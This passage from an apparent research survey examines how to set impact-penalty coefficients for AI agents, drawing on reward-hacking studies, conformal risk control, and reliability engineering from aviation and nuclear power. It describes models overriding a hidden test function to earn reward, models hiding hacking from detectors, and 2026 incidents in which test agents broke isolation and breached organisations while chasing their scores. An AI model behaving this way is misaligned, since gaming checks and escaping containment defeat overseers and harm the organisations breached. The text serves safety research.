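A rule that sets the KL budget from the amount of training data would need no true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a rule from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed. In this model, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM), where p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is ignored, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles the budget.

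They tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and plain log M explained 99.0%, a negligible difference. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. These tests cover the height of the peak, but the KL budget depends on its position, for which the support is still mainly theoretical. The rule also gives only a proportion, so the designer would need at least one proxy whose peak she already knew.

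### Predicting failure from smaller models

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied reward hacking in code-writing models at a small scale to predict how it would behave at a larger one. In one task, the model was told that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but it wasn't shown the function. It could therefore write its own version that passed anything and earn full reward without solving the problem.

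They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. For each programming problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It learns from real training runs how each batch of attempts shifts those probabilities, including how a rewarded hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on others.

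Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the predicted order of the plans correlated with the real order at 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs of the same plan varied so much. The team then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6% later with these than with four ordinary orderings.

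Of all this work, this result comes closest to an engineer's record of failures, and it has similar limits. The large model trained on the same problems with the same kind of loophole as the small one, so the result is little evidence about a loophole that only the large model could find. The researchers could recognise hacks because they had hidden tests and a correct solution for every problem. A threshold of half the attempts would also be reached far too late if the harm were serious. The reported predictions covered model size, the order of the problems, the number of attempts and the learning rate. Applying the method to the KL coefficient would be a natural next experiment.

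### Noticing the decline during training

A developer who can't predict the peak may still be able to stop soon after passing it. *EvalStop* (2026) compares ways of deciding when to end RLHF runs on shared computing platforms. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time, but only 57% of the stopped runs were hacking, and 64.5% of the healthy runs were stopped too. Stopping when the training loss levelled off stopped only 38.3% of the hacking runs. The third method used scores from a separate evaluation. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were hacking, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. However, the evaluation has to track what the developer wants, or it becomes a second proxy with its own peak.

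Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for signs of reward hacking inside the reward model instead. Their reward model compresses each reply into a short list of numbers. Before optimisation begins, they record where the starting model's replies usually lie in this space. During training, they count outliers, which are replies so far from the usual region that fewer than 1% of ordinary replies would fall there. A rising share of outliers signals hacking, and the developer can use it to decide when to stop the run or to choose a penalty coefficient, without gold scores. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, replies that GPT-4 judged to be hacked consistently appeared as outliers.

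The outlier count measures how unfamiliar a reply is, so it can miss a harmful reply that resembles ordinary ones and flag a good reply of a new kind. Miao and colleagues also propose penalising outliers during training. Deng and colleagues warn that when developers build a hacking detector into the reward, models may learn to hide their hacking from it. A developer who uses the outlier penalty would therefore need a different detector to check whether it had worked.

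## Adjusting the coefficient from failures seen in use

A designer can keep adjusting λ after deploying the agent. Overman and Bayati replaced AUP's fixed λ with one that rises whenever the agent does harm and falls slightly whenever it doesn't. Their rule needs no failure record at the start because it builds one during use. This works well for small, frequent harms that people can fix, but much less well for catastrophes.

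### How the rule moves λ

The designer chooses a violation rate she will tolerate, α, and a step size, η. After each action, she scores the harm as a loss from 0 to 1 and updates the coefficient:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Suppose η is 0.1 and α is 0.05. A harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, and λ holds steady when one action in twenty does harm, which matches the designer's 5% target.

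*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) had already used this kind of rule to tune simulated robots and trading programs. The rule is one of the "conformal" methods, which use a system's past errors to guarantee an error rate while assuming very little about the data.

Overman and Bayati's guarantee mainly requires that the agent always have a baseline action that causes no loss, and that the designer observe every loss. The overseers must also penalize every other action, so that the agent always chooses the baseline when the coefficient is above some threshold, L. The guarantee holds for any situations the agent meets, even if an adversary picks them.

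The proof is short. Adding up the updates over T actions gives

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × T)

This is plain arithmetic and holds for any losses at all. Once λ reaches L, the losses stop, so λ can never climb more than one step above L. Substituting L + η for the final λ gives the bound:

average loss ≤ α + ((L − starting λ) / η + 1) / T

The last term shrinks as T grows, so in the long run the average loss is at most α.

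In the first version of the three-plan example, the usable range is about 0.47 to 1. With the settings above and a starting λ of 0, the agent carries out the drastic plan five times, which raises λ to 0.475. It then carries out the modest plan once, which lowers λ to just below the range, and from then on it carries out the drastic plan every twentieth time. In total, it carries out the drastic plan 10 times in the first 100 actions and 55 times in the first 1,000. The rule quickly brings λ to the bottom of the usable range, which the designer couldn't calculate without knowing the impact of every harmful plan, but λ keeps falling below the range, and each time it does, the agent carries out the drastic plan again.

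If the drastic plan has an impact of 8 instead of 20, there is no usable range of λ. The rule then settles near λ = 1.25, where it meets its 5% target but the agent never does useful work. The agent carries out the drastic plan one time in 20 and does nothing the other 19 times.

Late or mistaken reports of harm weaken the guarantee. If a loss can go unreported for up to D actions, the bound grows by D/T. Random errors in the scores average out over time, but if the scores are consistently too low, by 0.02 on average, the real rate can settle at 7% instead of 5%. With a target of one in a million, an average error of two in a million could triple the rate.

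### Two text adventures

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which a player can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. They used two of the games and ran each setting ten times for 100 moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, scoring each of about five available moves from 0 to 10. Five overseers, all running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same moves for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty.

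The games have no move for doing nothing, so the baseline was the move with the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, so a player whose every option involved a violation could choose the least bad one without a loss. λ started at 0, and η was 0.1.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
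| Always the baseline | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 40 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 56 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54 | 30.0% | 435 |

In the first game, the 15% target removed about two-fifths of the violations with no clear loss of reward. In the second, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth.

The guarantee is weak over only a hundred moves. If L were 1, the bound for the 5% target would be 16%. The actual rates were much closer to their targets than the theorem guarantees. The rate slightly exceeded the 5% target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs.

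Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, in separate calls, and its labels determined both the losses and the baseline. This weakens the experiment, because any kind of harm it overlooked would not have raised λ or appeared in the table.

In their test on a coding agent, the rate of harmful changes also stayed close to the target.

### A gridworld with seasons

An appendix compares the moving λ with AUP's fixed one in a world where the danger changes. An agent crosses a board of 120 squares where eight species live. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, in a cycle of 50 steps. The agent does harm by entering an occupied square, and the loss is 1 whether the square holds one animal or ten. The fixed λ was 0.2, and the moving λ had a target of 22.5%.

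Over runs of 1,000 steps, the two agents did harm about equally often (22.5% of steps with the fixed λ and 22.9% with the moving one). The agent with the moving λ earned more reward, 70 compared with 62. Its rate of harm also varied less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points compared with 1.3.

Overman and Bayati also ran both agents for 70 steps from the same starting board in each season, and added up the animals in the squares they entered:

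| | Fixed λ | Moving λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer: harm | 88 | 61 |
| Summer: longest wait, in steps | 24 | 14 |
| Winter: harm | 19 | 55 |
| Winter: longest wait, in steps | 33 | 12 |

They regard the extra harm in winter as the correct trade-off, because each square held fewer animals and the agent explored nearly twice as many squares. But the harm score already counts animals, so it allows for the emptier squares. Over the two short runs, the agent with the moving λ did slightly more harm, 116 compared with 107. Two runs are too few to prove much, but the result is possible because the rule received only a yes or no at each step, so it could control how often the agent did harm but had no information about how much.

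### What an average can hide

This matters far more when one harm can be a catastrophe. A 5% target over 10,000 actions allows 500 actions with a loss of 1 each. The guarantee is the same whether the agent sends 500 rude emails or sends 499 and wipes out a hospital's records.

In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot met its target for average distance from people and still hit somebody. The robot had to cross a busy area, where the pedestrians' movements were recorded from real people. λ set the reward for keeping away from people, and the rule adjusted it so that the robot's average distance from the nearest person would be at least two metres. With the step size η at 50, the robot averaged 3.3 metres and hit somebody. With λ fixed at 0, it averaged 4.1 metres and also hit somebody. With η at 100 or more, λ rose fast enough as people approached, and the robot crossed without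 a collision. Each setting was tested on one crossing of one scene, so the exact step size means little. But the designers could distinguish 50 from 100 only because the robot had a collision at 50.

Factory inspection has a similar problem. According to *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a system can meet its average target and never catch a rare type of defect. If 999 defects in 1,000 are scratches and one is a crack, a system that catches every scratch and no cracks misses only 0.1% of defects. The paper controls the average over groups of items, so that rare defects count, and gives severe defects more weight. This helps with cracks because inspectors have seen them before.

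### When nothing goes wrong

λ falls by η × α with each harmless action. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a λ of 1 reaches zero after 200 harmless actions. The basic version of the rule lets λ fall below zero, which turns the penalty into a reward for impact. Overman and Bayati prevented this in the coding test by keeping λ from going below zero. A designer can set a higher floor without losing the guarantee, because a floor can only make λ larger, but she would have to choose it without any failures to guide her.

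Suppose an agent would cause a catastrophe at any λ below 0.3. Starting from 1 with a 5% target, λ falls to 0.3 after 140 harmless actions. With a target of one in a million, it takes 7 million. A stricter target delays the catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. Only a target of zero stops λ from falling, and then λ stays at the designer's initial value until the agent does harm.

The bound is also weak for rates this low. With η at 0.1, a starting λ of 0 and L at 1, its last term is 11/T, which falls to one in a million only after 11 million actions. A larger step doesn't help enough, because the term stays above 1/T however large η is. The designer could remove the term by starting λ at 1.1, one step above L, but with a target of one in a million, the agent would then choose only the baseline for its first million actions.

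Overman and Bayati say their method is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events" and describe it as a complement to monitoring individual actions. The first catastrophe would add 0.095 to λ, but that increase helps nobody if the catastrophe destroys the company running the agent or kills everyone.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) start from this difficulty in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Most guarantees for agents that learn as they go assume that no single mistake is too harmful. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a tiny average loss, but only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. They therefore study the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Their agent never learns how risky an action was, but it can ask a mentor what to do, and it can assume the mentor's choice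 in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

They prove that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, the agent can ask more and more rarely while its total risk beyond the mentor's own falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to environments that the agent's actions can change permanently.

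The mentor replaces the failure record, since the agent learns what is safe without trying anything dangerous. This method is only as good as the mentor's knowledge, and it doesn't produce a value for λ. But it supports making the agent ask a person whenever a situation is unlike those it has asked about before, which a designer could combine with any λ.

### Methods for rare and severe losses

Testing an agent before use has a similar limit. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of their method that chooses the setting from n test cases. Even if no test shows harm, this version can't guarantee a rate of harm below 1/(n + 1), so a thousand harmless tests can support a target no stricter than about one in a thousand.

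Flood forecasters face the same limit, and Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, found a partial way round it. Suppose a regulator wants to know a river level that the water will exceed on only one day in 10,000, but the forecaster has 1,000 days of data for calibration. The standard conformal method returns an infinite level, which is certainly safe and no use to anyone. Pasche and colleagues extrapolate from smaller floods instead. Under mild conditions, values above a high threshold u follow roughly the same family of curves:

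chance of exceeding u by more than z = (chance of exceeding u) × (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how slowly the probability falls as values become very large. The forecaster estimates both from the floods she has seen.

A designer could try this with scores for harm. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs score above u, σ is 1, and her estimate of ξ is 0.2. One run in a million should then exceed u by more than about 27. If she has only 100 runs above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.12. Any ξ from about 0 to 0.4 is then plausible, so the 27 could be anywhere from 9 to 97. Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee holds only under certain assumptions and as the sample becomes very large.

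Researchers have also used extreme value theory to train agents. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* because a limit on an agent's average cost does not account for rare, severe events. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to protect financial positions against large market movements. In normal conditions, these networks behaved much like ones trained directly on the worst losses in the data, but lost less in extreme scenarios.

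Counting violations works badly in training too. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain that as the permitted chance of a violation shrinks, agents see too few violations to learn from and training becomes unstable. Their alternative stays stable under strict limits when cost signals are frequent, but a designer who has seen none is not in that situation.

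In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted the moving λ to control the average loss among the worst outcomes, such as the worst 15%. The original rule can't do this because a single large loss can change which outcomes belong to the worst 15%. Their version therefore learns a cut-off for bad outcomes while adjusting λ.

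They tested the rule on toxic replies from a language model and on a portfolio of shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. It kept the average of the worst outcomes near the target, while a fixed setting chosen from early data was usually far too cautious. The largest cuts in the portfolio's shareholdings came during crises such as 2008. A rule that reacts to losses makes sense for an investor, because she can lose money in a crash and hold fewer shares the next day.

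Their tests covered only the worst 10% to 25% of outcomes, and the guarantee weakens rapidly for rarer ones. The extra term in the guarantee shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/T. Using the constants in the proof and losses from 0 to 1, the term is about 15/√T for the worst 15% of outcomes. For the worst one in a million, the proof provides no guarantee until the agent has taken more than 10²² actions. Real performance would probably be much better than this worst case, but nobody could check without seeing some of those outcomes.

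*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the same kind of average using data collected in advance. Its guarantee requires the test cases to resemble those seen in use, and the loss to move in only one direction as the setting increases. Impact penalties can violate the second condition, as they did in SafeLife when a larger λ led agents to destroy the yellow cells.

### Counting small violations instead

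Extreme value methods work best when severe outcomes are larger versions of ordinary ones, as with floods. A designer who sets λ by counting small violations is hoping that an AI catastrophe would also be a larger version of those violations. For example, she might raise or lower λ based on how often an office agent makes unauthorised file changes.

This could give her a large margin if measured impact grows in proportion to harm. In the earlier example with 10 points of reward at stake, preventing every harm of 0.01 or more required a λ of 50, while preventing only the worst possible harm required 0.5. If each file change causes 0.01 of harm and is worth 10 points to the agent, the rule would keep λ near 50, about a hundred times the value needed to prevent the catastrophe. However, the agent might do no useful work at that setting.

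Now suppose one catastrophe is also worth 10 points, but the penalty assigns it an impact of only 0.1. The agent gains from causing it whenever λ is below 100, so at λ = 50 it would do so at the first opportunity. Until then, the record of file changes would have matched the target exactly.

Raising λ can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another, as it did with green and yellow damage in SafeLife. A designer who adjusted λ there in response to green damage could have made the agent much more destructive.

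The small violations also need to have the same causes as the catastrophe. An agent that deletes the wrong file through carelessness might one day delete the wrong database, and a λ that makes it careful about files may make it careful about databases too. Counting small violations gives reasonable evidence about such accidents, but poor evidence about an agent that has the wrong goal and knows which violations its designer counts. That agent could avoid all of them, and each harmless action would lower λ. With η at 0.1 and a 5% target, 100 well-behaved actions would bring λ down from 0.5 to 0. If the agent then did something terrible, the guarantee would still hold, because its average loss would be about 1%.

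The designer can prevent this by setting α to zero, so that violations raise λ but good behaviour doesn't lower it. If L is 1, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0, the agent's total loss can then never exceed 11, however long it runs. But after enough small mistakes, λ might be so high that the agent stops being useful. The designer would then have to decide whether to lower λ herself, and a run of harmless actions would not be enough evidence that this was safe.

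## Incidents, near misses and failure-free operation

A designer who wants to lower λ after a run of harmless tasks can calculate an upper bound on the rate of harm. Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without doing harm, and each task carried the same small probability p of harm, independently of the others. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After 300 harmless tasks, this bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million harmless tasks, or about 4.7 million tasks if one of them does harm.

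The rule assumes that the tasks represent the agent's future work, that the agent doesn't change, and that somebody notices every harm. If people notice only one harm in ten, the bound becomes 30/n.

An agent that rarely fails can still do harm often if it is used heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure by the number of queries. By that calculation, an agent that does harm once in a million tasks and completes 10 million a day does harm ten times a day on average. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. In the same paper's tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma almost never did but failed to refuse a request 14.1% of the time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also factors in how often the dangerous situation arises in use and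 how severe the harm is, but treats the resulting figures only as illustrations.

### Software that must almost never fail

The rule of three was already a problem for aircraft engineers decades ago. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

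In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. Their example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years.

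Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed six faults from a program. They estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold.

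They also calculated what an observer should expect who starts with no opinion about a system. After a time t₀ without failure,

chance of a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 90% chance of running another 111. Much greater confidence would require strong grounds from before the test began.

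Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that the limit on what anyone can prove about software depends on the system and the evidence. They denied that the 1993 paper had set a fixed limit, as some readers thought. Cheap computers had by then made very long simulated tests possible, but this left doubts about the tests themselves, such as whether they could recognise a wrong answer.

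AI agents are in this position now. Three million ten-minute tasks would take one copy of an agent 57 years, but 1,000 copies could finish them in about three weeks. The designer can run that many tasks, but she has much less reason to believe that the simulated tasks resemble the real ones, or that the agent behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

### Confidence from before the test

Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty as aircraft engineers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) mentions a likely target of one fatal event in 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death.

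Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, estimate the chance that the next stretch of use will be free of accidents, which is easier than estimating the failure rate. They need one judgement in advance, the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all, and they make the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

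Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period without an accident. The chance that it gets through a further period k times as long is then

(P + (1 − P) × s^(1 + k)) / (P + (1 − P) × s)

With P = 0.9 and k = 5, this has a minimum of 0.94, when s is about 0.69. A worse fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a milder one probably won't cause one soon. One safe year therefore supports about 94% confidence that the next five will also be safe. If P is only 0.5, one safe year supports 95% confidence in safety for little more than the next two months.

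Growing use shortens the period that a safe record covers. Bishop and colleagues show that if a manufacturer adds cars at a steady rate, a year of safe operation covers about the next year and a half instead of the next five years. AI use can grow faster. If it doubled every six months, the safe record would cover about the next 15 months, however long the agent had already been running.

The method suits simple systems for which a high P is believable. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system passed expensive checks but was certain to destroy the rocket. A designer might defend P = 0.9 for a warehouse agent if she has simulated its every command, but even P = 0.1 would be hard to defend for a general-purpose language-model agent.

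The record of failure-free operation also starts again with each new model. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose last n products were all good enough. With no other information, the chance that the next product will also be good enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 86% after five good products.

### Clean tests of AI models

A test that finds no harm is more informative when harm is common. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that gives no harmful replies to 520 test prompts, and compares two possible rates of harm, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and at rates around one in 100,000 the result barely helps distinguish them.

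Skilled attackers can learn much more from each attempt. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, for example from even to nine to one. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much at the 0.1% rate. An attack that works on 90% of both kinds gives no information when it fails. But the tester has to know both percentages, and for catastrophic behaviour nobody has a set of known safe and unsafe models to measure them on.

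Importance sampling is another way to estimate how often rare events happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies it to language models because, with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. The experimenter makes an altered model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful reply one time in ten and the original would give it one time in a billion, each occurrence counts as a hundred-millionth of a failure. The estimate will be too low if the altered model never produces a harm that the original would eventually cause.

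The number of attempts that a clean test record can justify also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start an agent ten times at each stage, and it fails every time. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, they can allow it 169 attempts at single stages and still be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task. If it keeps the stages it has passed, they can allow only 10.

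The forty failures are the same in both cases. If the stages are equally hard, the failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at each stage. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 17,000, but an agent that keeps its progress can pass the stages one at a time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the stages are no easier in real use than in the test, which the test doesn't check.

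### Near misses at nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers have very few meltdowns to learn from, so they also count the events that might have become meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979 to do this. Its staff read plant operators' reports and look for events that could have led to severe damage to the reactor core if other things had also failed. They take the failures that happened as given and calculate the probability that such damage would have followed. The NRC counts the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

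In an invented example, a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power. Two diesel generators should start, but each fails one time in 20. If neither starts, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the operators fail to restore power soon enough to prevent core damage. With both generators working before the storm, the chance of core damage is 1 in 4,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1). If one is already broken when the storm arrives, the chance is 1 in 200.

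Suppose the generator was broken for ten days and no storm came. In such cases, the NRC calculates the *increase* in the probability of core damage. If such a storm comes once in 20 years, the chance of one in those ten days is about 0.14%, and the broken generator raised the probability of core damage by about 7 in a million, which makes this a precursor even though nothing happened.

The calculation requires a model of the whole plant. Engineers must know which events can start an accident, which safety systems then have to work and in what order, how often each system fails, and how often systems fail together. If there is a 1% chance that bad fuel stops both generators, the risk from the storm when both are in working order rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 800. NRC staff map the observed failures onto accident sequences in such models (NRC, 1999).

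The programme finds few serious cases. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 165 operator reports in 2024, of which staff screened out 141 and analysed 24. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events reviewed for 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold, 26 passed one in a thousand and three passed one in ten.

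These figures give a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents to expect. The probabilities add up to about 0.36 if every event is at the bottom of its band, and about 3.6 if every event is at the top. US power plants had one core meltdown in that period, at Three Mile Island in 1979. That is within the range, but one accident is a weak test of the estimate, and this one is presumably among the events counted. Most of the total comes from the three worst events, so the thousands of harmless reports hardly affect it.

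### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack that August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation that month. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

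At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute's figures come from something closer to a controlled experiment. Of 122 test runs with safeguards switched off, ten (about 8%) contained actions that nobody had authorised. If the runs were independent, the true rate probably lies between 4% and 15%. Ordinary users, whose agents have safeguards, may see a lower rate.

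The Hugging Face attack doesn't give a similar rate. Seven hundred of 1,200 agents is 58%, but the agents were in contact, so their decisions weren't independent. For the rule of three, the attack is closer to one failure in one trial than to 700 failures. If agents can pass on what they have learned, little is lost when an attempt fails, and a clean test of isolated agents covers far fewer attempts in use. Anthropic's three organisations are also a count, and calculating a rate requires the number of tests in which a breach was possible.

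The incidents are better evidence about causes. The agents at Hugging Face were apparently pursuing information about their score, behaviour that a misspecified objective can produce. Anthropic's tests were set up incorrectly. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that investigators have traced modern aircraft accidents involving software to wrong requirements or wrong assumptions about the surroundings, rather than to programs that failed to meet their specifications. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, checking the boundaries of a test may prevent more harm than more testing inside them.

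The delays in identifying and disclosing incidents are also worrying. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Some of Anthropic's breaches stayed undisclosed for months. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, calls a failure "hidden" if nobody would notice it in normal operation, like a flat spare tyre. It argues that training an AI system to pass tests for bad behaviour can turn visible failures into hidden ones. A month with few reported incidents could then mean that fewer failures occurred or that more of them were hidden.

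The NRC calculates how close reactor incidents came to a catastrophe, but the same calculation would be hard to do precisely for these incidents. The essay contrasts industrial engineers, who have decades of data and detailed causal models, with AI companies, which have benchmarks. Suppose a breach would lead to catastrophe only if four further things went wrong, and an analyst can say only that each has a probability between 1% and 30%. If the four are independent, the probability that the breach leads to catastrophe is anywhere from one in 100 million to about 0.8%. But they might share a cause, as the two generators did with bad fuel.

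If an office agent tries to delete a customer database, the company can make a narrower calculation. It can find out how often its backups fail and how often staff notice a deletion too late. It can then estimate the chance that each attempt would have caused a permanent loss, and add up those chances over a year.

### What the incidents can tell a designer about λ

None of the agents in these incidents appears to have had an impact penalty. In effect, they all ran at λ = 0, so the incidents can't show how harm changes as λ rises. A rule for adjusting λ during use couldn't be based on these failures either, because it needs data on what the agent does at each value tested.

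Rerunning the UK institute's tests at one higher value of λ would be a start, but 122 runs are too few. An experimenter needs about 550 runs at each value to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, and about 47 million to have the same chance of detecting a fall from one in a million to one in two million.

An incident can help a designer correct λ even if it doesn't give her a rate of incidents. The condition λ ≥ B/κ depends on κ, the smallest penalty on any harmful action, and her estimate of κ is too high if she has overlooked a harmful action with a smaller penalty. When an incident reveals such an action, she can calculate the impact her penalty would have assigned to it. In the example with a capped reward, B was 1 and the smallest known impact of a harmful plan was 8, so a λ of 0.125 was enough. If an incident had a measured impact of 0.5, the condition would require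 a λ of 2, and the agent would no longer carry out its modest plan.

The Hugging Face attack suggests one way such a gap could arise. Suppose the attack would have gone just as well with 699 agents as with 700. Each agent's decision to join then changes almost nothing in the world compared with doing nothing. A penalty on the state of the world, calculated separately for each agent, could therefore be close to zero for all 700. AUP might still penalise each agent for the access it gained. If it didn't, the designer would have to measure the impact of the whole group, and none of the gridworld or SafeLife experiments tested a group.

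### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some failures can never enter the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, pointed out that people can't find a catastrophe in their own past if it would have left nobody to find it. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe of some kind happened in a given period, and Q the chance that observers would survive it. Among histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe is

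PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 0.5 and the probability that observers survive it, Q, is 0.1. About 9% of survivors would then find a catastrophe in their past. If they took that share as the probability of a catastrophe, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If Q is zero, survivors will never find a catastrophe in their past, whatever P is.

The same effect had weakened the safety argument for the particle collider in New York State. It applies to the outcomes for which a designer would most like a failure record, but not to broken vases, deleted files or the break-in at Hugging Face, which leave plenty of witnesses.

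The philosophical question of whether survival is evidence that the risk was low makes little practical difference for AI so far, because capable agents have existed for such a short time. Even if survival counts in full, an observer who knows only that two years have passed without a catastrophe should assign just a 50% chance to another two years without one.

This effect applies to near misses too, but less strongly. If an event has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, people survive to record it 999 times in 1,000. If the chance is 90%, they survive only one time in ten. The record therefore includes nearly all the mild near misses and few of the worst, and at nuclear plants the few worst events made up most of the estimated risk.

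## Expert judgement and the choice of a safety target

A designer with too few failures to calculate a rate can ask experts how small the penalty on a harmful action could be. That question has a correct answer, but nobody knows it. She might also ask what probability of catastrophe would make the agent unacceptable. No measurement could answer that, because it depends on what people value and who bears the risk. A committee that agrees on a single factor, as NASA's engineers did with 1.4, answers both questions at once, and nobody can tell afterwards how much each answer affected the number.

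In a report on expert judgement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed value judgements among the things experts can offer, but limited the report to estimates expressed as probabilities.

### Weighting experts by their answers

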